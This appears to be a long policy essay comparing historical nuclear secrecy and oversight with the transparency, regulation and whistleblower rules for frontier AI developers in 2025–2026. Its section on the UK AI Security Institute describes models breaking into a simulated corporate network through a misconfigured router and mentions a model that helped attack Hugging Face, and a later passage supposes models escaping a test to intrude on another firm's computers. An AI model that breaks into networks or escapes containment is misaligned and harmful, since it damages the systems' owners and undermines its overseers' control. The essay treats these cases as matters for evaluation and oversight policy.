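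Secrecy was easier to justify in 1961 than in 1969. A description of how the switches worked might have helped someone sabotage a bomb or set off a stolen one. But the Air Force had retired that type of bomb by 1966, three years before Jones wrote his memo. Even in 1961, officials could have said, without explaining how any of the safety devices worked, that most of them had not prevented an explosion.

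### The plutonium injections

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients to learn how the body gets rid of it. The results helped set safety limits for workers, but at most one patient was told what was being injected.

In April 1947 an Army colonel, O. G. Haywood, wrote to an official at the Atomic Energy Commission that it should release no document about experiments on humans that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and should classify such papers as secret. He did not mention foreign enemies or weapon design in the memo. Three months later, doctors in San Francisco injected plutonium into a railway porter named Elmer Allen, the last of the 18 subjects.

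A 1986 congressional report described the injections but did not name the patients. In November 1993 the reporter Eileen Welsome named several of them in *The Albuquerque Tribune*, and O'Leary acknowledged the experiments a few weeks later. The government released Haywood's memo in 1994. An advisory committee that Clinton appointed found records of about 4,000 government radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974, many at harmless doses. It also found that officials had withheld papers on the exposure of workers and people living near nuclear sites because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity.

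Haywood's memo became public 47 years after Allen's injection. Allen had died in 1991, about two years before the public account of what had happened to him. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 people it had injected with plutonium or uranium, only one of whom was still alive.

The case is a serious problem for any system that relies on the good faith of the people keeping the secret. A reviewer who saw only the title and "secret" stamp on one of those medical papers would have had no reason to suspect that it was classified to avoid embarrassment. The rules now forbid classifying documents for that reason, but the ban is useful only if someone independent can read the full document and compare it with the stated reason for withholding it.

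### What AI companies must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in effect since January 2026, requires each large developer of frontier AI to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. When the developer releases a frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act copies most of this but takes effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a similar law.

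The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against them since August 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
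| What the public gets | Safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments at release | The same | Summaries of the framework and of a report on each model, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What companies may cut | Trade secrets, and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security or break the law | The same | Commercially sensitive details, and anything that would weaken safeguards |
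| Must they justify cuts in public? | Yes, as far as the need for secrecy allows | The same | No |
| Does a regulator get the full text? | Not automatically | Not automatically | Yes, unless national law forbids it |
| Is there an appeal against a cut? | No | No | No |

California's redaction clause allows only "necessary" cuts, but the company decides what is necessary. The company must describe each cut's character and justification, though it can shorten the justification if explaining the cut would reveal too much. It must keep the uncut text for five years, but the act doesn't require it to show the text to anyone or to publish it after that. The clause covers only documents that the company itself publishes to comply with the law, so it probably doesn't apply to Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment.

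Only the Attorney General can sue a company that breaks the California law, for up to $1 million per violation. That is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. New York will allow up to $3 million for repeated violations. The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have let the Attorney General read a company's safety plan with only the redactions that federal law required. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same redaction clause as California's law. However, Davis Polk (2026) notes that New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to make detailed rules, which might define an adequate justification for a redaction.

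*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the Californian approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while public bodies verify what they say. For redactions, the law relies much more on trust than on verification. EU officials, by contrast, can read nearly everything, but they must keep it confidential, and the public may get only a summary. An EU official could therefore catch a misleading redaction that a Californian would miss, but a European reader would have to trust the official.

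### Models that fall outside the rules

Companies have to publish much less about unreleased models. In California, a company must publish risk summaries when it makes a model available to others for use. This applies even if only selected organisations get access, unless they are mainly evaluating the model or helping to develop it. If only the company's staff use the model, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months. The state's public records law does not give the public a right to see these summaries. New York will have similar rules.

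The laws also cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If Kaplan's account is right, the duty to publish risk summaries may not have applied to most of the Claude models released in 2026, though Anthropic published long reports anyway. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. It must consider whether outsiders can verify which models are covered, which they can hardly do when the computing figures are unpublished.

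Both states forbid companies from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" shows how hard it might be to prove a violation, because the best evidence that the phrase was misleading was in a private document.

Outsiders can more easily notice when a company has published nothing at all. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's view that this may have broken the law. The group needed only OpenAI's promise and website to make the accusation. This is a good reason to make companies list in advance exactly which documents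 they will publish and when.

California may go further. In November 2026 a state report recommended compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and wider reporting of incidents (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations are not law. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that two recent Californian laws on AI auditors don't require any developer to hire an auditor.

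### Which nuclear rules could work for AI

A written guide to what can be withheld would be the easiest part of nuclear review to copy. It could always let companies withhold model weights and working attacks, and always require them to publish their overall risk estimates and total scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Companies would need a specific reason to withhold anything else. They would still argue about those other items, as officials did about nuclear secrets, but they could no longer treat a staff survey and a training method as equally sensitive. The guide should be public, unlike many nuclear guides.

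California already requires companies to give reasons for cuts, but a company could justify dozens of them with one general sentence about trade secrets. Readers would learn more if companies gave a reason beside each cut. A company could explain, for example, that the missing passage is a measurement of research speed, that rivals could use it, and that the conclusion depends on it. METR already gives readers some of this information about the cuts to its own work.

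Any fixed release date for unredacted AI reports would have to come much sooner than one for nuclear records. The executive order on ordinary secrets generally opens records after 25 years, with many exceptions. The W88 warhead entered service in the late 1980s, so evidence about its safety could still be useful after 25 years. Freely downloadable AI models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If California made companies publish their unredacted reports after five years, the wait would be 15 times as long as that lag.

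A one-year delay would protect most trade secrets for as long as they were worth much. Readers would get the information too late to decide whether to trust the model in question, but they could compare what the company had said with what it had known, and use that record to judge its next claim. Details of attacks that still work would need a longer delay.

An appeals panel as slow as ISCAP would be useless for judging a particular model. Even a 90-day limit on rulings would be longer than Anthropic's average internal lead of about eleven weeks. But if the panel decided that staff surveys are not trade secrets, that ruling would also apply to the next risk report, and companies might stop making redactions they expected the panel to overturn. The panel could not copy ISCAP's membership, because officials from different agencies can share secrets with each other but rival companies can't.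 It would need members with no stake in any AI company, who would be hard to find.

Property law also limits how much of the declassification system the government can copy for AI companies' records. The government can release its own secrets whenever it likes, but a company owns its trade secrets. In a 1984 case about pesticide safety data, the Supreme Court ruled that the government might have to pay a company if it disclosed trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential. It owed nothing for data the company had submitted knowing the law allowed disclosure. A law that set release dates for future AI risk reports would therefore be easier to defend in court than one that released the confidential summaries companies have already sent to California.

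## Hearings, regulators and parliaments

A public body with legal power can demand documents that a company or agency would rather keep private, and question the people who wrote them. It can test the evidence in open hearings, or in private on the public's behalf. But it also has to want to find problems. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated American nuclear power stations from 1954, often seemed not to want to find them, because Congress had also told it to promote nuclear power.

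### An accident study the commission withheld

In 1957, while Congress was deciding how to insure nuclear power stations, its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the Atomic Energy Commission how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory analyzed a case in which a reactor lost its cooling water, and both the emergency cooling and the containment building meant to trap the radioactivity failed. It estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*), as well as 43,000 injuries. The commission published the figures, called the probability of such an accident "exceedingly low" and admitted that nobody knew what it was. Time magazine later judged that the study had probably turned more people against nuclear power than anything its critics had argued.

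In 1964 the committee asked for an update. Brookhaven's new figures were worse because reactors had grown and contained more radioactive material. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* lists 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage.

To put these numbers in context, the commission tried to estimate how likely such an accident was. One contractor concluded from the few operating records available that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. That upper limit mostly reflected how little experience anyone had with reactors, but with 1,000 reactors running, it would allow two major accidents a year. Another method, which relied partly on judgment, put the yearly probability of a major accident at one reactor between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion. The two estimates differ by a factor of at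 least 200,000. If every accident killed 45,000 people, the contractor's limit would mean up to 90 deaths per reactor per year, while the other method would mean at most one death per reactor every 2,200 years.

The commission's staff thought the estimates were useless, and the commission left the whole update unpublished, although it never classified it. It refused requests for the update from opponents of nuclear power and from Mike Gravel, a US senator from Alaska. In 1973 Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue, and officials decided they had to release the update, about eight years after Brookhaven had done the work.

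The commission had some reason to worry that people would remember the 45,000 deaths and ignore the probability. But it could have published the death toll with both probability estimates and explained why it trusted neither estimate. People would then have known that officials had tried and failed to calculate the probability of a disaster they called all but impossible.

### The emergency cooling hearings

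A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the radioactive waste in its fuel keeps decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency systems have to flood the core before the fuel melts. By the late 1960s reactors were so large that melted fuel might break through the containment building, so public safety depended heavily on these emergency systems. In 1970 and 1971 engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model heated with electricity. Much of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core.

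The commission issued interim rules for the cooling systems in June 1971. Opponents raised the problem at licensing hearings for individual reactors. But the board at one hearing held that about a third of their objections challenged the commission's own rules, and set those objections aside for possible referral to the commission. In November the commission announced a single national hearing on the rules, which ran, with long breaks, from 27 January 1972 to July 1973.

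Ford and Kendall (1974), who both took part for the critics, list the participants as the commission's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, 18 electricity companies and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups. The Union of Concerned Scientists supplied the coalition's technical arguments. The board that took the evidence consisted of commission employees, and the commissioners would make the final decision, so the hearing was hardly neutral. However, the coalition could question the other side's witnesses, whereas the public can normally only send in comments when an agency writes a rule.

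The commission's panel of reactor experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, stayed away. Its chairman wrote in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (Siess, 1972) that the committee should advise the public only through written consensus reports. The coalition therefore could not ask any member about doubts that the reports had left out.

Internal documents showed that others at the commission had similar doubts. In June 1971 two of its engineers, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned in a memo that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough to justify licensing reactors. Staff witnesses had received written advice not to disagree with established policy. Under questioning, Rosen and several engineers from Oak Ridge, a laboratory that did safety research for the commission, still said they had reservations about the interim rules. Critics accused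 the commission of trying to silence a dissenting staff member.

The witnesses had shown that the commission was relying on computer calculations that nobody had checked against a realistic experiment, and that some of its own experts were uneasy about this. They had not proved that emergency cooling would fail. In December 1978 engineers in Idaho simulated a large pipe break in a small working reactor, and the fuel stayed cooler than the calculations had predicted. The critics were right that the evidence was weak, but they had probably been too pessimistic about how well the cooling would work.

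The commission tightened the rules in December 1973. It lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel in an accident from 2,300°F to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). It also told companies which cautious assumptions to use in their calculations, such as adding 20% to the standard figure for heat from radioactive decay. The critics had wanted more. Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) records that an appeals court upheld the commission's refusal to close 20 existing plants or make them run at lower power.

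In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and put nuclear research and weapons under a separate agency. The hearing was one of several causes. Another was a 1971 court ruling that the old commission had neglected environmental law. According to Wellock, the hearing had made the commission look like a zealous promoter with little commitment to safety, and even members of the Joint Committee, usually its allies, said they were interested in breaking it up. The reactor safety experts who had stayed away from the hearing began meeting in public in 1973. According to a history published by the NRC, those meetings have been an important source of their influence since then.

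The new reactor cooling rule took about two years from announcement to adoption, and most AI models would be out of date by then. A similar hearing could still settle a more lasting question, such as how a company should test for hacking ability. But a hearing on AI might be harder to hold in public than the cooling hearing was, because most reactor safety data were not legally secret. It would need closed sessions to discuss working attacks, and the companies would probably ask for many more.

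### The Rasmussen study

In 1972 the commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to calculate how likely a reactor accident was and how much harm it would do. Some officials hoped his study would bury the Brookhaven figures. James Ramey, the most influential commissioner, resisted letting Rasmussen study the harm, and joked, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it."

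Ramey relented in May 1973, after Rasmussen roughly estimated the probability of a meltdown with serious health effects at one in a million. Rasmussen's team then traced how individual valves, pumps and power supplies could fail, and combined the probabilities. Their draft of August 1974 put the overall accident probability at one in 17,000 per reactor per year. This figure isn't quite comparable with the earlier one, because most of the accidents it covers would have harmed few people. But for 100 reactors, it means an accident about every 170 years, whereas the one in a million that officials were used to means one every 10,000 years.

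Critics attacked the finished study for poor data and for comparing its uncertain estimates with well-measured risks such as plane crashes, and in 1979 the NRC partly rejected it. Then, at Three Mile Island, a small leak and human error partly melted a reactor core. Rasmussen's team had identified both as major dangers. The commission had paid for the study largely to reassure people, but it still learned something unwelcome because the team calculated the risks instead of relying on officials' assumptions.

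### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could inspect commercial reactors, but not the plants that made nuclear weapons. The Energy Department both ran those plants and judged their safety, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had done with reactors. In 1988, after serious problems at several plants, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The President nominates its members and the Senate confirms them. They have security clearances and about 100 staff, some of whom are based permanently at the main sites.

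The Board can subpoena witnesses, hold public hearings and send recommendations to the energy secretary, who must publicly accept or reject each one. It cannot fine anyone or close a plant. It also publishes regular reports from its inspectors with the secret details left out, so a resident of Los Alamos can read that workers mishandled a container of plutonium without learning anything about the warhead it was meant for.

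In May 2018 the Energy Department restricted the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's access. Under the department's Order 140.1, contractors had to go through department officials before answering the Board's questions, and the department could withhold documents about decisions it had not yet made. The order excluded many less hazardous buildings from the Board's oversight. It also treated the Board's job as protecting people outside the sites, which left out the thousands who worked inside. The department said it was clarifying who was responsible for what.

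The Board held public hearings on the order and told the department that it conflicted with the law. In December 2019 Congress sided with the Board, guaranteeing it prompt and unfettered access and confirming that its job included protecting workers. The department revised the order the next year.

The dispute shows that a legal right to information can be much weaker in practice, since Congress took 19 months to restore the right the Board thought it already had. But the Board could at least appeal to a law and complain in public hearings, while no such law guarantees METR's access to Anthropic.

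### The UK's published hacking tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models and publishes many of its results. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, one of its upcoming models. On 1 December, AISI published evidence directly relevant to this claim.

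AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The network had separate sections for office work, management and research, and software that monitored each computer for attacks. Unlike earlier AISI networks, it had no deliberate way in. The models started with no passwords, on a computer connected to the network, and had to obtain a scrambled copy of the research section's administrator password without human help.

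EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 11, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model that helped attack Hugging Face in July, in none. An unrelated equipment fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. The median successful attack cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a shorter time, presumably for the fastest run.

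If the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would have less than a one in 20 chance of succeeding in 12 out of 12 independent attempts. But AISI found a flaw in the network, which repeating the test cannot correct for. A wrongly set up router let the models pretend to be inside the network and reach protected computers without first breaking into the ones facing outwards. The results are therefore good evidence that the models can take over a well-defended network once they are partly inside, and weaker evidence that they could have got in from the internet.

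AISI listed other limits. Nobody was watching for intruders or responding to alarms, the computers lacked the most recent security updates, and a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. Real companies also use more cloud services. But AISI also noted that the models might have done even better with a larger budget, better tools or a skilled hacker guiding them.

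Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an evaluation by a private security firm, had found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict AISI's result. The most likely explanation is that the two used different targets. AISI's target, Zero Energy, was hardened but not fully, because a router was set up wrongly and a Windows protection was off. Because both organisations published some information about their tests, readers can at least see the disagreement and guess at its cause.

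AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that AISI tested the models with their hacking safeguards off, so the results do not show what a customer could do. The results support OpenAI's warning about the models' hacking ability, but they do not show whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough. The GPT-6.2 Astra results also came after the model's release in November, too late to inform the decision to sell it.

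AISI relies on companies to give it access and has no power to stop a release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that AISI expects to test models from other companies in future. The public doesn't get a full list of what AISI tests. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when a member of parliament asked in January 2026 which companies had given AISI early access to their latest models, a minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary". Readers therefore can't tell whether the published tests are typical. Publishing mainly the most striking results would exaggerate what models can do, and leaving out results that embarrassed companies would give people too much reassurance.

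Parliament has had trouble questioning AISI too. In July 2026, a committee studying AI and the workforce asked to meet the institute, according to a letter on the UK Parliament website. The committee waited almost two months for a reply, which proposed a date when members would be away.

### The unpublished American framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created the first federal system for reviewing frontier models before release, which FAS describes as voluntary. Companies give the government access to an unreleased model up to 30 days before they share it with trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, which Just Security argues courts would quickly have blocked unless an existing law allowed it or Congress passed a new one.

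A government that tests models has a good reason to keep its test questions secret, because companies could train their models to do well on them or learn how to hide an ability. But the White House, which said it had finished the framework on 1 August, has kept even the rules secret. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who is allowed to read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does stop them, a secret American rule could end the tests that AISI publishes, and British readers might not find out why.

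Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the Trump administration's AI testing framework, its legal basis and the names of the companies taking part. On 1 September it sued four government offices for these records under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release them (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). A court could order the release of the rules, but the act exempts classified information and companies' trade secrets, so the lawsuit probably won't reveal how any particular model performed.

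The framework matters more because the government has already restricted the models of a company outside it. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched that week. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, perhaps because a company that sells online cannot easily tell which users are foreign. The models returned on 1 July.

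Officials cited security concerns, but the government published no detailed finding that would let outsiders tell whether the models were dangerous on 12 June and Anthropic had made them safer by July, or whether the officials had overreacted and changed their minds. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court, so Anthropic would have had trouble getting a judge to examine the evidence even as closely as Warren did in the *Progressive* case.

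OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 two weeks later, but at the government's request it first gave only a small group of partners access, after sharing their names with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a wider launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, because no company can treat a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is critical of the administration, and Conner wrote both this article and the one in Lawfare, so the two are not independent. But the sequence of events supports the argument. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* likewise describes interventions in particular companies without clear rules. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, calling the system "opaque, almost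 vibes-based".

Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model for a short time. He wants Congress to require disclosure and allow companies to go to court. The strongest argument for the present system is speed. Officials can review a model in a month, whereas the cooling hearings took two years. But officials could publish the rules and a short reason for each decision without slowing the reviews much. Without this information, the public can't use a model's approval as evidence that it is safe. Officials might have approved it because it passed every test, because its safeguards made up for a bad result, or because the company had connections in the White House.

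### The FTC's subpoenas

In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

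The FTC can ask a federal court to enforce its demands for documents and testimony, a power that METR and AISI lack. It is not limited to the documents a company chooses to share, and it can question an executive about an email that contradicts a public statement. If it finds that a company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, it can sue or negotiate a settlement that binds the company for years. A company that breaks such a settlement can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

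The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigates harm to consumers, so only some safety claims fall within its remit. Claims that a chatbot is safe for children, or that a product's safeguards stop hackers from misusing it, clearly do. Anthropic's statement that AI was speeding up its research "not yet by a factor of 2" is harder to treat as a consumer issue, because hardly anyone relies on it when buying a subscription. An unreleased model has no customers, so the FTC might have to argue that the company misled people about the products it does sell.

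The law requires the FTC to keep most of what it collects confidential during an investigation. If the FTC sues, the public will see its accusations and some of the evidence. If it settles, the public will normally see the complaint and the terms, but the company does not have to admit anything. If it closes the case quietly, the public may learn almost nothing, even if investigators read thousands of documents that would have reassured people.

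Readers may also wonder about the agency's motives, because the administration has been fighting Anthropic in court since early 2026 over military use of its models. Retaliation is a less likely explanation because the inquiry also covers OpenAI. Publishing the findings would also let people judge the evidence without having to trust the investigators.

### A British committee asks for METR's report

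In November 2026 a UK parliamentary committee wrote to request the unredacted version of METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic. No regulator had publicly made such a direct attempt to see what the company had redacted. A committee can request a document without showing that anyone broke a law, and it can publish what it receives.

Committees of the House of Commons can order people to produce documents, but this power is weak in practice. They cannot enforce an order against someone outside the UK, and both METR and Anthropic are American, although Anthropic has an office in London. If a person in Britain refuses, the House can declare them in contempt, but it has not fined anyone since 1666. The companies can also object that the report contains trade secrets, and METR would have to consider its agreement with Anthropic before handing anything over.

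A British parliamentary committee once obtained and published internal documents that Facebook wanted to keep from the public. In November 2018 Ted Kramer, the head of a small American software company that was suing Facebook, visited London on business. He had the documents, which a California court had sealed. The committee, which was investigating disinformation, sent an official to his hotel with an order to hand them over, and published about 250 pages in December. They showed Facebook executives discussing which companies should get access to users' data.

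The committee was lucky that Kramer came to London and that he had the documents with him. It was also willing to publish papers that a foreign court wanted kept secret, and parliamentary privilege protected it from being sued for doing so. A committee that obtained METR's report would have to decide whether publishing any of it really would help a rival company or a hostile government. It could publish the rest, or take evidence in private and report only its conclusions. If it reported only its conclusions, the public would have to trust the committee too, but neither Anthropic nor METR would have chosen its members.

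## Insiders who disclose risks

A parliamentary committee can demand a document only if it knows the document exists, and often an insider has to tell it. Insiders can also reveal that the experts behind a confident public statement disagreed with one another. Engineers at the Atomic Energy Commission did this at the hearings on reactor cooling. Evaluators such as METR hear about some disagreements in private interviews with staff, but the company can redact what the evaluators write.

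Outsiders usually can't tell whether an insider saw all the evidence, whether colleagues who saw the same evidence agree, or whether a grievance has biased the account. They can judge an insider's claim much more easily if the insider shows how to derive it from published data.

### Gofman and Tamplin on radiation limits

John Gofman, a chemist and physician, founded the biomedical division of the Livermore weapons laboratory in 1963. The Atomic Energy Commission funded it to study how radioactive releases affected people. Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, led a group there. In 1969 the commission wanted an answer to the physicist Ernest Sternglass, who claimed that fallout had killed about 400,000 American infants and unborn children. Tamplin calculated that the true number was probably about 4,000 at most. By his and Gofman's account, officials welcomed the criticism of Sternglass but wanted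 Tamplin to publish the 4,000 estimate separately in a specialist journal, where most readers of the criticism would not have seen it. Tamplin refused.

That October, Gofman and Tamplin examined the official limit on public exposure, which allowed the average American to receive 0.17 rads a year (a rad is a unit of radiation dose) on top of natural and medical radiation, or about 5 rads over 30 years. They estimated that each rad raised a person's risk of cancer by about 1%, so 5 rads would raise it by 5%. Cancer was killing about 320,000 Americans a year, so a 5% increase meant 16,000 extra deaths a year. By early 1970 they thought the effect was about twice as large, which meant 32,000. They wanted the limit cut to a tenth or less.

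The commission replied that nuclear power stations released far too little radiation to bring the average near the limit. It also objected that Gofman and Tamplin had extrapolated from people who received large doses, such as survivors of the atomic bombings, and that small doses might do proportionately less harm. The first point was correct but was a poor defence of the limit because, as Gofman and Tamplin pointed out, if the industry didn't need to release that much, the commission could lower the limit at little cost. In June 1971 the commission proposed that new power stations keep their neighbours' exposure to about 3% of the old average limit. Gofman and Tamplin were only part of the reason, since Minnesota had already tried to impose stricter limits.

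Both men said they were punished. Tamplin lost most of his staff and accused the laboratory of censoring his papers. Gofman lost the funding for his cancer research and left Livermore in 1973. The commission denied retaliating. Outsiders could see that the staff and money were gone, but they could not tell why.

In November 1972 a committee of the National Academies reviewed the evidence and estimated that exposure at the limit would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. The most likely figure was less than a fifth of Gofman and Tamplin's 32,000. But the committee also called the limit "unnecessarily high", which had been Gofman and Tamplin's main practical point.

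Their numbers have held up better since then. Radiation agencies now commonly assume a 5% chance of fatal cancer for each sievert of exposure, and 0.17 rads is about 0.0017 sieverts. For the 205 million Americans of 1970, that gives

205,000,000 × 0.0017 × 0.05 ≈ 17,000 deaths a year

This estimate is close to Gofman and Tamplin's first figure, about half their second, and nearly three times the committee's best estimate. Like theirs, it assumes that harm is proportional to dose even at tiny doses, which some scientists still dispute. The commission was right that nobody would receive the doses used in this estimate. At a hundredth of a rem (the usual unit for these limits) or less, the same formula gives at most about 1,000 deaths a year, and the average dose from power stations was far smaller.

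Gofman and Tamplin had published their assumptions, so scientists could have this argument, and readers did not have to decide whether to trust two unhappy employees.

### What nuclear workers can disclose, and to whom

Gofman and Tamplin could publish because the effects of radiation on people were not Restricted Data. An engineer who found that a particular warhead might explode in a fire could not legally tell the public how, because the Atomic Energy Act has no exception for safety. The act allows a fine for current and former insiders who knowingly give Restricted Data to anyone not authorised to have it, even if they neither intend nor expect any harm to the country. The engineer could also lose their clearance, and with it their career.

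An engineer can still report risks to people who are allowed to hear about them. Since 1978 a federal law has protected workers at nuclear power stations who report safety problems to their employer or the regulator, or testify about them. Congress extended the law in 1992 to the contractors who run the Energy Department's plants and laboratories. A 1999 law lets those contractors' employees take classified evidence of certain kinds of wrongdoing to the department's inspector general, the FBI, or the congressional committees that oversee the department.

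These channels can work well when the listener has the power to act. The SRAM-A missile, for example, came off alert bombers within weeks of the laboratories' warning to the Senate. But if the listener does nothing, the engineer can't appeal to the public without risking prosecution, and the public may never learn that anyone gave a warning.

Whistleblower protection also has a gap when a contractor retaliates under government pressure, which is roughly what Gofman and Tamplin alleged. congress.wiki's *Senate Floor* (2026) records that in May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to protect whistleblowers, including contractors, from reprisals ordered by federal employees. The House listed it for consideration on 30 November, according to Newsroom America.

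### The agreements AI employees sign

An employee who reveals an AI company's secrets is more likely to face a lawsuit than a prosecution, and may also lose a lot of money. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

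They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of law, while many of the dangers they feared came from legal activity. Federal trade secret law has the same weakness, since it lets employees give secrets to officials in confidence only to report a suspected violation of law.

Even a good law can be hard to use, because an employer can nearly always offer another reason for firing someone. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies, and not for her objections. As with Tamplin's staff, outsiders can't tell which account is true.

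### California's law and the federal bill

California's SB 53 has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. A pending federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect more of them.

| | California SB 53 | Federal bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
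| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of federal law, a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger", or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| Whom they can tell | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager, or certain colleagues who can investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague who can act |
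| Does it cover telling the press? | No | No |

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who could benefit from SB 53. An engineer who finds a danger outside their own job may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect them if they reported that the company had broken the law. The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

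Suppose an OpenAI employee had realised in June 2026 that the company's models might escape from a test and break into another firm's computers. SB 53 would probably not have protected the employee for warning the state unless they reasonably feared a disaster on the scale the law requires. Sayidali and colleagues think the federal bill's lower threshold suits such cases better. SB 53 would be more useful to a safety employee who knew that the company had misled the public about catastrophic risk, because doing so violates the law itself. That employee could show the Attorney General the private document that outsiders cannot see.

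SB 53 also makes large developers set up an anonymous internal channel for reports, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the law restricts the confidentiality terms companies can impose. The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), goes further on remedies. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A successful worker would get the job back, along with damages, legal costs and double the lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

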